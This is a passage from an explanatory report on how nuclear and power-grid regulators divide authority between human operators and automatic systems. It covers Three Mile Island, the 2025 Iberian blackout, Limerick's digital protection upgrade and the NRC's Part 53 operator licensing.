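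The comparison is weakest on accountability. If A's operator doubts a proposal, she can ask the RCC's staff, who must also be certified, what they assumed. They can check their model and tell her if it is out of date. Under *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019), the region's regulators approve the RCC's establishment and costs, and investigators can question its staff after a blackout. Software might generate an explanation for its advice, but only its developers and the managers who approved it can answer for it, and they are unlikely to be on shift at night.

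An operator also has much less time to consider advice about a fault that is already happening. Having to write a justification before refusing could delay the right action, so the company could let her refuse immediately and explain once the grid is stable.

Article 42 requires reasons only for refusing a recommendation, which is a small burden when recommendations are rare. The Nordic RCC made 17 for a year of outages, but a program could make that many in an hour. With hundreds per shift, a tired operator might accept doubtful advice with one click rather than write a paragraph refusing it. This would encourage automation bias, and managers might take the high acceptance rate as proof that the software worked well. The company could make refusals quick to record and ask operators to explain a random sample of acceptances.

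## Who has authority when automatic systems act

An operator can decline advice only if there is time to consider it. Protective equipment often acts before anyone could object, so operators have to exercise authority over it in another way.

The NRC's rules rely on automatic systems to make a reactor safe in the first minutes of an emergency, and on licensed operators to check those systems, back them up and decide when to stop them. NERC's standards rely on automatic equipment to clear faults and stop a collapse, and on operators to keep the grid far enough from its limits that the equipment is seldom needed. The European rules divide the work similarly, but they require each TSO to set out its automatic and manual emergency measures in one plan.

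| | Automatic systems | People | Stopping or overriding the automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Reactor trip, emergency cooling | Manual trip, recovery afterwards | Licensed operators may stop emergency cooling once certain conditions hold |
| North American grids | Fault clearing, emergency load shedding, remedial action schemes, generation control | Redispatch, switching, manual load shedding | Operators can suspend generation control and disarm some schemes beforehand, but cannot recall a relay trip |
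| EU grids | Fault clearing, emergency load shedding, generation control | Redispatch, switching, manual load shedding | Much the same, within each TSO's plan |

### Starting and stopping a reactor's safety systems

Several independent sensors measure each quantity that can trip a reactor. In a common arrangement, four channels monitor coolant pressure and any two together can trip the reactor, so one broken sensor can neither shut down the reactor nor prevent a shutdown. In a pressurized-water reactor, the protection system cuts the current to the devices holding up the control rods, which then fall into the core.

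Safety injection responds to a loss of coolant. If the pressure falls too low, pumps force borated water into the reactor. The water replaces what is leaking out, and the boron helps keep the chain reaction from restarting.

Operators can start both systems by hand. Plant procedures tell them to trip the reactor if an automatic trip should have happened but has not, and they do not need a manager's permission. An unnecessary trip might lose the company a day or two of production, which is much less serious than a damaged core.

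Stopping a safety system is deliberately harder. Engineering standards incorporated in NRC rules require a protective action to run to completion once it starts, and an operator must then take a separate step to return the system to normal. Before shutting off the injection pumps, a crew typically checks that the coolant is well below its boiling point, that pressure is steady or rising, that the system holds enough water, and that a steam generator can remove the heat. Operators need the authority to stop injection because unneeded water can overfill the system and force water out through the relief valves.

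### Three Mile Island

These conditions owe much to an accident in which operators cut back an automatic system that was working correctly. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied feedwater to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Coolant pressure rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor tripped within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

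Coolant escaped through the valve and the pressure kept falling. After about two minutes, safety injection started automatically. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates coolant pressure. They had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because it would lose the steam cushion that absorbs pressure changes. They concluded that the system held too much water. About two and a half minutes after injection began, they shut off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

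The pressurizer level was misleading because the leak was at the top of that tank. As the pressure fell, water boiled elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer while the reactor was losing coolant. No instrument showed the operators how much water covered the core.

More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then part of the core was uncovered, and roughly half the core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages.

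Preventing operators from stopping safety injection would have avoided this mistake, but would leave a crew unable to stop an injection that started by accident. An earlier incident also suggested that the fault went beyond one crew's judgment. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there, who had similar training, misread the same symptom in the same way and cut back the injection. They found the valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was unharmed.

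After Three Mile Island, the industry kept operators' authority to stop injection and rewrote the procedures for using it. Crews now respond to measured symptoms, such as how far the coolant is from boiling, so they can act correctly before they know what has failed. Companies also installed instruments that make a coolant shortage easier to recognize.

### Who may manipulate the controls

Section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations contains the main rules on who may control a reactor. These rules were still in force in early October 2026, while the September proposal was pending. Under paragraph (i), a company may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, with exceptions such as supervised trainees.

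Paragraph (j) covers equipment that is not part of the controls but may affect reactivity or power. People may operate such equipment only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. In a pressurized-water reactor, for example, drawing more steam to the turbine cools the water returning to the core, which normally raises reactivity. A technician who wants to test the turbine's steam valves therefore has to get the operator's consent first.

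These paragraphs also help explain why American reactors generally stay off automatic generation control, which lets a grid company's software raise a gas plant's output without anyone's approval. To change a reactor's output, the grid operator typically telephones the plant, and a licensed operator makes the change.

Paragraph (i) does not rule out automation inside the plant. Many reactors have a controller that moves the control rods to hold the coolant at a chosen temperature. The company includes this controller in the design the NRC reviews. A licensed operator decides when to use it and can switch to manual control.

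Under paragraphs (x) and (y), a company may take reasonable action in an emergency that departs from its license conditions or technical specifications (the plant's binding operating limits) if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. At an operating plant, at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand.

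Suppose a crew has lost its normal cooling water and could connect another source, but the technical specifications forbid the valve arrangement this would require. The senior operator on shift can approve the connection without first reaching the plant manager or the NRC. The company must then report the departure from the specifications to the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most.

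This authority applies to written limits and does not give a crew general permission to override automatic systems it distrusts. The newer Part 53 has a similar provision, which requires approval from at least a senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator, according to eCFR. Generally licensed reactor operators work at plants that credit no human action to mitigate events.

### Relays, load shedding and remedial action schemes

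Grid operators have less control over automatic protection while it is acting. When a relay detects a short circuit, it opens the breakers before the alarm appears on the operator's screen. The operator can arrange for a faulty relay to be taken out of use beforehand and can decide afterward whether to put the line back into service, but cannot intervene in between.

Under-frequency load shedding works similarly. As the frequency falls, relays at substations disconnect a block of customers at each set level. Engineers choose the levels and the blocks in advance, and no operator approves the disconnection.

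A remedial action scheme responds to a particular event. In the N-1 example, two parallel lines each carry 600 megawatts. A scheme could disconnect 200 megawatts of generation at the sending end as soon as either line failed, leaving the other line at its limit of 1,000 megawatts. This lets the operator use more of both lines every day, but the operator depends on the scheme to work. Operators arm some schemes only when flows are high enough to need them. Under NERC's PRC-012-2, in effect since 2021, the reliability coordinator must review a new scheme before the company puts it into service.

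Operators have the most freedom to intervene in automatic generation control. They can suspend it and dispatch power stations by hand, for instance if a broken meter is distorting the area control error. This is possible because the controller works over seconds and minutes, and other reserves respond to frequency without it.

### The authority to shed load

NERC's TOP-001 standard requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to keep their areas reliable, either by acting directly or by issuing operating instructions, and these actions can include shedding load. The emergency standard, EOP-011-4, in effect since October 2024, requires companies to have plans for manual load shedding that they can carry out in time. The plans must also minimize overlap with the automatic scheme, because an under-frequency relay can't shed load that operators have already disconnected by hand.

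Operators do not always use the authority they have. During the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had failed, and its operators did not realize how serious their position was. The official investigation found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron could have stopped the blackout from spreading. The operators had most of an hour to do this after the first important line failed.

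Operators in Texas did use this authority during the winter storm of February 2021. Power stations were failing in the cold, and the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz in the early hours of 15 February. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more power stations could have disconnected to avoid damage. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered local utilities to shed load, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds below it. Its lowest point was a few thousandths of a hertz above the level that would have triggered automatic load shedding.

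Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196, in force since December 2017, requires each TSO to design a system defense plan. The automatic part includes load shedding as frequency falls, which in continental Europe must start by 49.0 hertz and cover about 45 percent of demand by 48.0 hertz. Under the plan's manual procedures, a TSO can instruct power stations to change output or order local companies to disconnect customers. These orders are much faster than the regional recommendations that a TSO can decline.

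The regulation also provides for automatic schemes against voltage collapse, in which the voltage falls too low. The plans dealt less with voltage that rises too fast, which turned out to matter in Spain.

### How much time an operator has

The time margin shows whether a person can realistically be responsible for an action:

Time margin = time available − time required

An operator, however well trained, cannot be the main protection if the time required to act exceeds the time available. The time available runs from the first usable sign of trouble until action would come too late. The time required includes noticing the problem, working out what it is, deciding what to do, doing it and waiting for the equipment to respond.

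Companies rely on operators to stop accidental boron dilution, which slowly raises reactivity. Under its review guidance, the NRC looks for at least 15 minutes between the alarm and the loss of shutdown margin, the reserve that keeps the reactor shut down after the rods go in. If a slow crew needs six minutes to find the source and close a valve, it has nine minutes to spare. A company can test the six-minute figure on its simulator.

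NERC's most serious grid limits are called interconnection reliability operating limits, and breaching one could lead to instability or cascading outages across a wide area. Operators must bring the grid back within each limit in a set time of no more than 30 minutes. If they have the full 30 minutes and redispatch takes 18, they have 12 minutes to spare and can still shed load if a power station responds too slowly.

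But the 30 minutes are a legal deadline, and the grid could fail sooner. While the limit is breached, the grid may be running normally but unable to survive the loss of one more line, and that line could fail in the third minute. The deadline limits how long the risk lasts, whereas the dilution figure is calculated from how fast the reactor's condition changes.

The times required in the table below are assumptions, except for Texas. The last two rows are based on the sequence of the Iberian blackout, described in the next part, and on the assumption that an operator needs two minutes to connect equipment by hand.

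| Situation | Time available | Time required | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron dilution, after the alarm | 15 min | 6 min | 9 min |
| Breach of a NERC interconnection limit | 30 min | 18 min | 12 min |
| Low frequency in Texas, 2021 | 9 min | 4 min 23 s | 4 min 37 s |
| Iberia, from the start of the voltage rise to the first major trip | 57 s | 2 min | −1 min 3 s |
| Iberia, final cascade | 8 s | 2 min | −1 min 52 s |

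Operators can have enough time to act and still make a bad decision. At Three Mile Island, well over an hour passed before the core began to uncover. The crew could have restored full injection at any point in that time, but they misunderstood the plant's condition.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years. It was also the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. A panel of 49 people from TSOs, regional coordination centres and regulators investigated the blackout and published its final report on 20 March 2026 (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

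The voltage problem came partly from how Spain ran its solar and wind plants. Most absorbed reactive power, which lowers voltage, in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Conventional power stations could adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed, but few were running in the south-west, where much of the solar generation was. Stations farther away could not easily make up for the shortage.

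The trouble began with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across the grid. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes one that started at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes, and another that started at 12:19 and lasted about three. Operators at the Spanish TSO, Red Eléctrica, reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. They also set the direct-current link to France to carry constant power.

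The first three measures raised the voltage. Reconnecting lines spread the same power over more of them, and cutting exports reduced the flow across Spain. Both left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised their voltage. Disconnecting the reactors removed equipment that would have held the voltage down.

The operators were following a protocol agreed between the French and Spanish TSOs. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), their measures damped the oscillations, and the voltage afterwards was still within its operating range. Operators then reconnected some shunt reactors, which helped steady the voltage until 12:32. At that time, shunt reactors with about 58 percent of the available capacity were connected. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but someone had to switch them in by hand.

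The final sequence left no time for that:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts over the next 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begins to disconnect across several provinces |
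| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the Iberian grid collapses |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage and caused others to disconnect. Load shedding began as designed when the frequency fell, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. Bialek explains that it made the overvoltage worse, because the disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power. Even so, an operator able to stop load shedding could not have prevented the blackout by doing so.

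### What operators could have done earlier

Red Eléctrica had better opportunities to act before 12:32. A power station it had counted on for voltage control in the south-west became unavailable the night before, and the company did not schedule a replacement. It later told another station to connect, but the blackout happened before that station did so. Starting a large gas-fired station can take hours, so the decision not to schedule a replacement mattered more than anything an operator could have done in the last minute.

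*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, is more critical of the operation that morning than the panel's account is. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage. Operators switched one southern shunt reactor six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period, they took 17 shunt reactors out of service, connected five lines and changed two voltage settings on a direct-current link.

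Switching this quickly makes it hard to see what each action has done. Contingency analysis typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so if an operator makes ten changes between runs, the last results no longer match the grid. It is unclear whether this happened in Spain, because EPRI does not know which programs Red Eléctrica used or whether they warned of the voltage rise.

EPRI also asks why operators did not start more hydroelectric units, which can often connect quickly and help with both voltage and oscillations. In recorded calls with a local distribution company, Red Eléctrica's operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling generation in the south. They cited the market's merit order, which puts cheaper power stations first, as an obstacle to getting more of it. The recordings do not show whether the operators believed they could depart from that order.

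That uncertainty matters because an operator with legal authority may still hesitate to make an expensive choice. However, the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's work, and Endesa supplied the recordings. Both had reason to welcome attention to the TSO's decisions.

Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that its reactors and capacitors had worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that some power stations were supposed to provide. The panel found fault on both sides, because some conventional stations had absorbed less reactive power than required and the reactors depended on manual switching. According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and the amount generators were supplying.

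Legal responsibility is still unsettled. Bialek reports that Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, opened cases against Red Eléctrica and large power companies in April 2026 and had not announced results by August.

### Moving decisions from the control room to the settings

The panel recommended more automatic voltage control, along with better information for the people who supervise it. The summary below follows Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026):

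| | In April 2025 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Operators switched them by hand | Switch them automatically |
| Generators | Renewable plants did not adjust to voltage | Use dynamic voltage control wherever possible |
| Reactive power reserves | Operators could not see the full shortfall | Show the available reserves in real time |
| Spain's 400-kilovolt grid | Voltage could reach 435 kilovolts | Keep it between 380 and 420 |
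| Defense plans | Mainly designed for falling frequency | Detect and respond to rapid voltage changes too |

The panel called its recommendations voluntary. Spain had already begun one of the changes in October 2025, when Red Eléctrica started authorizing renewable plants to control voltage.

Automatic reactor switching is established technology, and the French TSO uses it on about half of its such equipment. EPRI also describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which 35 devices switched automatically and helped prevent a collapse. However, poorly coordinated devices can switch too often or overcorrect the voltage. Automatic switching would probably have helped in Spain, since the panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade.

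Someone still has to choose the voltage at which each reactor connects and how long it waits. That person makes the same kind of decision as an operator with a switch, but makes it months earlier and for every future event. In all three regimes, human authority over automatic systems consists mostly of choosing such settings in advance and making decisions that are slow enough for an operator to make during a shift.

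Correct settings therefore matter as much as skilled operators. In Spain, some plants had overvoltage protection set below the required level, so they disconnected while the grid voltage was still within its permitted range. No operator could correct those settings during the cascade, and Red Eléctrica's staff may not have known about them.

Of the three regimes, the nuclear one gives the regulator the most control over settings. A plant's technical specifications include limits for its main automatic safety systems, and the company generally needs the NRC's approval to change those limits. NERC requires generator owners to set voltage and frequency protection so that plants stay connected within defined ranges, but the owners choose the individual settings. The engineers who do this work usually don't need an operator certificate or license under any of the three regimes.

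## Moving nuclear control rooms from analog to digital

When a company replaces a reactor's analog protection equipment with software, it changes both the automatic systems and the operators' work. The company has to show the NRC that the new system will protect the core, and that a crew can use it and cope if it fails.

The main American example is the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, which has two boiling water reactors, a type in which steam from the reactor vessel drives the turbine directly. According to NRC (2026), Limerick is the first operating plant allowed to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one.

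### Why companies replace equipment that still works

In an analog protection channel, an electrical signal rises and falls with the measured quantity, and a circuit trips when the signal crosses a set level. The circuits drift with age, so technicians must test and recalibrate them regularly. Many plants also struggle to find spare parts because the original manufacturers stopped making them years ago.

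Constellation (2026), which owns Limerick, puts the cost of the plant's upgrade at $167 million and expects it to improve reliability, diagnostics and cyber resilience. The gain in cyber resilience is less clear, since an analog circuit has no software for an attacker to alter. The investment has time to pay off, because the license for Limerick's first reactor runs until October 2044.

Digital equipment can also check itself. At Limerick, self-diagnostics will replace many of the manual tests technicians now perform. The NRC kept manual tests for certain input and output modules because the diagnostics would miss some of their failures. If one of the processors that trip the reactor stops running its program on schedule, a timer sends a trip signal.

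Partial upgrades are much older. The NRC allowed digital electronics in the protection system at Turkey Point in Florida in the early 1990s, and Duke Energy installed digital protection at Oconee in South Carolina in 2011. Limerick's project is broader because one system will take over the reactor trip, emergency cooling, the valves that isolate the reactor and several related functions.

### One error in every channel

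Reactor protection relies on redundancy, which works well against random faults. Suppose each of four channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and any two working channels can trip the reactor. The trip then fails only if at least three channels fail. If they fail independently, the probability is about:

4 × 0.001³ = 4 × 10⁻⁹

That is 4 in a billion. If 1 percent of channel failures come from a mistake that all four channels share, the probability of losing all four together is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is 2,500 times higher. Adding a fifth identical channel would hardly reduce this probability, because it would share the same mistake.

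A common-cause failure disables several redundant channels at once. Analog equipment can have one, for example if the same technician miscalibrates every channel. Software is a greater worry because every channel may run an identical copy of a program too complex to test completely. If the program mishandles a rare combination of readings, all the copies will mishandle it at the same moment.

The NRC's main remedy since 1993 has been diversity, a different way to do the same job. A company assumes that the software has failed, then works through the accidents in its safety analysis. If the failure would disable a function the plant needs, the company must provide a backup that is unlikely to fail from the same error. The backup can be another automatic system or, if there is enough time, an operator. The control room must also have independent displays and manual controls for the most important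 safety functions.

A backup adds equipment that can itself fail or start at the wrong time. In May 2023, the Commission expanded the policy to let companies use risk assessments to justify other arrangements, which may include having no diverse automatic backup. A company might argue that a particular software failure would matter only during an accident so rare that a second system would barely reduce the risk. The company still has to address the common-cause failure and support its risk estimate with evidence, which is hard to get for software errors that nobody has found yet.

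### Which changes need a license amendment

Under Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, a company can make many changes to a plant without asking the agency first. Each change must leave the plant's technical specifications unaltered and pass eight tests. A change fails if, for example, it would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident, make a new type of accident possible, or let important equipment fail with a result that the safety analysis does not cover.

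The test about new results is often the difficult one for software. Suppose two feedwater pumps have separate analog controllers, and the safety analysis assumes that only one pump will fail at a time. If the company installs identical digital controllers, a single software error could stop both pumps. The company would have to show that this was sufficiently unlikely, redesign the controllers or apply for a license amendment.

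NRC guidance from 2018 lets companies support such a judgment with the equipment's design features, quality and operating history. The guidance covers less critical equipment, not the replacement of a whole reactor protection system. Limerick needed an amendment in any case, because its project rewrote large parts of the technical specifications.

### How Limerick would cope with a software failure

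Limerick's main system uses Westinghouse's Common Q platform. Its processors compare measurements with their limits, vote on whether to act and send commands to pumps and valves. Constellation is also installing a backup on a different platform, Ovation.

NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) contains the agency's evaluation of the design. Constellation simulated accidents and lesser disturbances at the plant, assuming that the main software did nothing. Some events, such as a seized recirculation pump, needed no action from the software. In others, including the loss of every connection to the grid, the remaining automatic systems were enough.

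The other events depend on operators, but none requires them to start a safety system manually in the first 10 minutes. The public evaluation omits how long crews need for these actions because that information is proprietary, so outsiders cannot calculate the time margin.

The limits in these simulations are looser than those that apply when the software works. If the failure coincides with a disturbance the plant can expect during its life, the radiation dose must not exceed 10 percent of the NRC's guideline dose for reactor sites. In a severe accident, it may reach the full guideline dose, provided the containment building remains intact.

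Software can also act when it should not. Constellation studied ten false actuations, such as emergency cooling that starts without a leak, and all ten required some action by the operators. To limit the effects of an error, the design divides functions among separate processors, and the analysis assumes that the error stays within one group of them.

The main system and its backup still share some equipment. Both send commands through the same type of interface module, so a defect common to every module could block both systems. The NRC examined these modules separately for hidden design defects before it accepted the overall design. The manual reactor trip buttons are wired directly and do not depend on the Common Q software. One control-room screen groups the readings and controls that operators could still trust if the main software failed.

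These digital systems still use fixed logic. NRC staff checked that the system responds predictably and within set times, and Westinghouse must trace each requirement through the design to a test. This tracing would be much harder for a learned model.

### Deciding what operators will do

NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing human factors work, has 12 elements. A company first plans the work and studies past operating problems. It decides which functions belong to people and which to machines, analyzes the resulting tasks, identifies the actions that matter most for safety and works out how many staff it needs. It then designs the displays, procedures and training, and tests them together. After installation, it checks that the finished control room matches the design and monitors how well people perform. Limerick followed the parts relevant to its upgrade.

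**Function allocation.** In some emergencies, Limerick's operators control reactor pressure by opening and closing relief valves by hand, which keeps one of them at a particular panel. The new design lets an operator hand this job to software, or choose a water level and have the cooling systems maintain it. Both functions are closed-loop control, but the operator decides when to use them.

Constellation expects these aids to reduce workload and save operators from walking between panels. They also shift the operator's job toward supervising automation. An operator who rarely controls pressure by hand may be slower to do it when the software fails, so crews still need to practice manual control.

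**Task analysis.** Specialists at Limerick listed 970 control-room tasks and found that the digital upgrade affected 196 of them. They included 89 of the affected tasks in test scenarios. Two licensed operators worked through these at Idaho National Laboratory, on a simulator made of large touchscreens. The team paused the simulator wherever a step would change, showed the operators the old and new versions, and asked them to think aloud.

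The sessions showed that operators needed simple navigation, related controls close together and more training on certain failures. The designers then aimed to let operators open any system's display in two actions or fewer. They also checked whether small and tall operators could reach the controls and read the screens.

The analysis found no need for a larger crew or different basic qualifications. Operators will be able to do some tasks from a control room screen that they now have to phone a colleague elsewhere in the plant to do by hand. NRC staff saw one example in which this cut the time from hours to minutes.

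### Testing the control room with a crew

Integrated system validation comes near the end of the process. Trained crews run realistic scenarios on a simulator with the finished displays and procedures to show that people and equipment work together. A display that is clear by itself may still cause trouble when an operator has to read it, answer a colleague and follow a procedure at the same time.

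Limerick had not reached this stage when the NRC approved its design. Constellation had run a preliminary validation with the smallest crew permitted, in nine scenarios covering accidents the plant was designed for and some more severe ones. NRC staff watched the scenarios. The crew completed all the important actions within the required times despite having little preparation. In one scenario, an automatic feature helped the operator finish the procedure sooner and prevented a second disturbance.

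The tests also added 26 discrepancies to the project's list, which had reached 319 by the validation report in March 2023. Constellation had closed 70 of them by then. The discrepancies ranged from possible safety problems to features that would be nice to have, and the company had to correct the most serious ones before using the new system. The NRC cautioned that the total did not measure safety, which seems fair, since a careful team will record more minor complaints than a careless one.

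Nine successful scenarios are good evidence that the design is workable, but weaker evidence of how the full range of crews at Limerick would perform, since some will be slower or less comfortable with touchscreens. The simulator also lacked some parts of the real control room, although NRC staff judged the effect on the results minor.

### Retraining before the switch

The company also has to update Limerick's plant-referenced training simulator with the new displays, the new automatic functions and realistic software failures. Crews who trained only on the normal screens would learn to use the convenient features but not what to do when they stopped working. The preliminary validation showed that the training course needed to cover a failure of the main protection system.

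Constellation plans to train the crews who take part in the integrated validation, then every other operator before it installs the system in either Limerick reactor, so no operator should first use the new controls during a real shift. This is stricter than NERC's six-month rule for changed tasks.

Limerick will install its digital control rooms in phases during refueling outages, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. If the first reactor changes over an outage or more before the second, operators who work on both will have to remember two sets of controls, and the company will need to keep training them on the old equipment until it is gone.

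In January 2026, Constellation still had to complete the integrated validation, the retraining and the installation. It also had to finish testing critical hardware against earthquakes, heat and electromagnetic interference before restarting the first reactor with the new system. It is unclear how far this work had progressed by October.

### Whether crews perform better with digital controls

Limerick's tests measured the crew against time limits. To find out whether digital controls improve performance, researchers need to compare them with analog controls.

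Sharolyn Converse compared computerized procedures with paper ones in an experiment for the NRC in the mid-1990s. Eight teams of two licensed operators ran a scaled-down model of a pressurized-water reactor, using paper procedures in some trials and a computer system in others. Each team handled one accident with paper and a different one with the computer.

| Measure | Normal operation | Accidents |
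|---|---|---|
| Errors | No difference | Half as many with the computer |
| Time to start the procedure | No difference | Faster with paper |
| Mental workload | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |

The reduction in errors is encouraging, but eight teams is a small sample, and the software is now about thirty years old. The slower start could matter in an accident that leaves the crew little time, but in one that develops slowly, making fewer errors would probably more than make up for it.

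The experiment also tested only procedures, so it cannot show how a crew would perform after its alarms, displays and controls all change together, as Limerick plans. A useful follow-up would have Limerick's crews handle the same accidents on the old and new simulators, including some in which the digital system fails.

### Turkey Point and the cost of approval

Florida Power & Light planned a similar project at Turkey Point. At a meeting in December 2020, the company told the NRC that it intended to apply in the second quarter of 2021 and install the system in one reactor in spring 2023. It proposed the Tricon platform, which the NRC had approved in 2012. NRC staff questioned how far the company could rely on earlier approvals, because its project differed in scope.

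Florida Power & Light applied more than a year late. Its request for Turkey Point covered the systems that trip the reactor, start the safety equipment and measure the neutrons in the core. The Turkey Point dates below come from the company's *Response to Request for Supplemental Information Regarding License Amendment Request 274* and a meeting summary by Miller, the NRC's project manager. The date the NRC accepted Limerick's application comes from the NRC.

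| | Limerick | Turkey Point |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 26 September 2022 | 30 July 2022 |
| Initial check by the NRC | Accepted for review on 9 December 2022 | More information requested on 15 September 2022 |
| Later review | 30 supplementary letters, the last on 1 October 2025 | Still under review on 17 February 2023 |
| Decision | Approved on 2 January 2026 | Probably not approved by January 2026 |

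The last entry for Turkey Point is an inference from the NRC's description of Limerick as the first project of its kind. Florida Power & Light may have withdrawn or postponed its request, or the NRC may have considered the two projects too different to compare.

Limerick's review took three years and three months. The industry has long complained that slow, unpredictable reviews lead companies to keep repairing old equipment when newer designs would be safer. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) describes the regulatory barriers as largely solved, but finds that companies were still reluctant to be the first to put a critical protection system through the NRC's newer review process. The laboratory helped develop Limerick's design, so it has an interest in the project's success.

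The NRC has accepted part of the criticism. In 2016 it began modernizing its digital rules, and in 2018 it introduced the process that Limerick used. The agency can now approve a design and the plans for developing it before the supplier has finished building and testing the system. This lets a company learn the NRC's decision before paying for the whole system, but some of the strongest evidence, including the integrated validation, comes after approval.

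The NRC noted in its January announcement that companies had already used existing flexibility to make smaller digital upgrades. It expects Limerick's approval to help other plants modernize. A Department of Energy program for existing reactors also supported the project, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick*.

Constellation caused some of the delay at Limerick. It mistakenly included proprietary information in the public parts of its application and had to replace the whole document a year later. It was still answering questions about hardware testing in July 2025. The NRC approved the upgrade on condition that the company finish those tests before restarting the first reactor.

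The $167 million is about $84 million per reactor, but Constellation's figure covers the whole project and does not separate out licensing. The next review of a proposal to use the same platform will give a better idea of what the review itself costs. The applicant can reuse much of Limerick's analysis, so another three-year review would strongly support the industry's complaint.

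## Licensing rules for reactors that need little or no operator action

Even with its digital upgrade, Limerick will rely on its operators in some emergencies. Some newer reactor designs need no operator action to keep an accident within safety limits. The NRC now has a less demanding license for the people who run such plants.

The license is part of 10 CFR Part 53, an optional alternative to the older rules for licensing nuclear plants. The NRC published Part 53 on 30 March 2026 (eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026), and it took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*). This section describes the operator rules as they appeared on 15 May on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations.

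Under Part 55, everyone who operates a power reactor needs an individual license, whatever the design. Under Part 53, operators need individual licenses only if the plant's safety analysis relies on operator action in an accident. Otherwise, they can work as generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs), whom the rule itself authorizes.

### When a plant counts as self-reliant

Part 53 calls a plant that can use GLROs a self-reliant-mitigation facility. Its design has to pass five tests, in which a "credited" action is one that the safety analysis relies on:

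- The plant meets the NRC's safety criteria without crediting any human action to mitigate an event.
- The risk assessment shows that it also meets the limits for the wider range of events analyzed without human help.
- The company's division of work between people and machines leaves no safety function dependent on a credited human action.
- Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures cannot credibly leave someone having to work them by hand.
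- No human action is important as an additional layer of defense.

The fourth test is the hardest to meet by automation alone. A design that let operators mistakenly reduce emergency cooling, as they did at Three Mile Island, would fail this test even if its automatic systems could work without operator action.

Part 53 accepts both natural behavior and engineered protection as ways to keep operators from interfering with a reactor's cooling. For example, a small reactor might lose its decay heat through the vessel wall to naturally rising air. An operator would find it hard to interfere because there is no pump to stop or valve to close. Another design might cool the core from a tank that drains by gravity when a valve opens. If an operator could close that valve too early, the company would have to prevent this, such as by adding an interlock that holds the valve open.

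The NRC decides whether a design meets the criteria when it approves the plant's operating license, and the company must keep the design within them afterward. A plant that fails any criterion is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, and its operators need individual licenses.

### What a GLRO may do

The general license covers anyone whose job may involve manipulating the plant's controls and who meets its conditions, so a new generally licensed reactor operator (GLRO) does not apply to the NRC for a license or receive a license document. The license applies only where the operator is employed and ends when the operator leaves that job, so it is no more portable than an ordinary NRC license.

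The company trains and examines its GLROs. Training must include practice at the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator. The company decides how often to retest each operator. If an operator fails, the company must remove them from licensed duties until they have retrained and passed. The company can waive the initial examination if its approved program allows this.

The NRC regulates the company's programs more than the individual operators. It must approve the training program, the examination program and the staffing plan before the company uses them, and it can send someone to watch an examination. The company reports the names of its GLROs once a year, so an operator could work for months before the NRC learned their name. The NRC can still demand information from a GLRO and suspend their authority for breaking the rules or endangering the plant. GLROs must also report felony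 convictions and take part in the plant's drug and alcohol testing.

Much of a GLRO's work is administrative. They must judge whether equipment is fit for service, keep the plant within its technical specifications and radioactive release limits, control maintenance, and notify the authorities when required. In an emergency, they must also be able to interpret plant data, send out staff, and carry out their part of the emergency plan.

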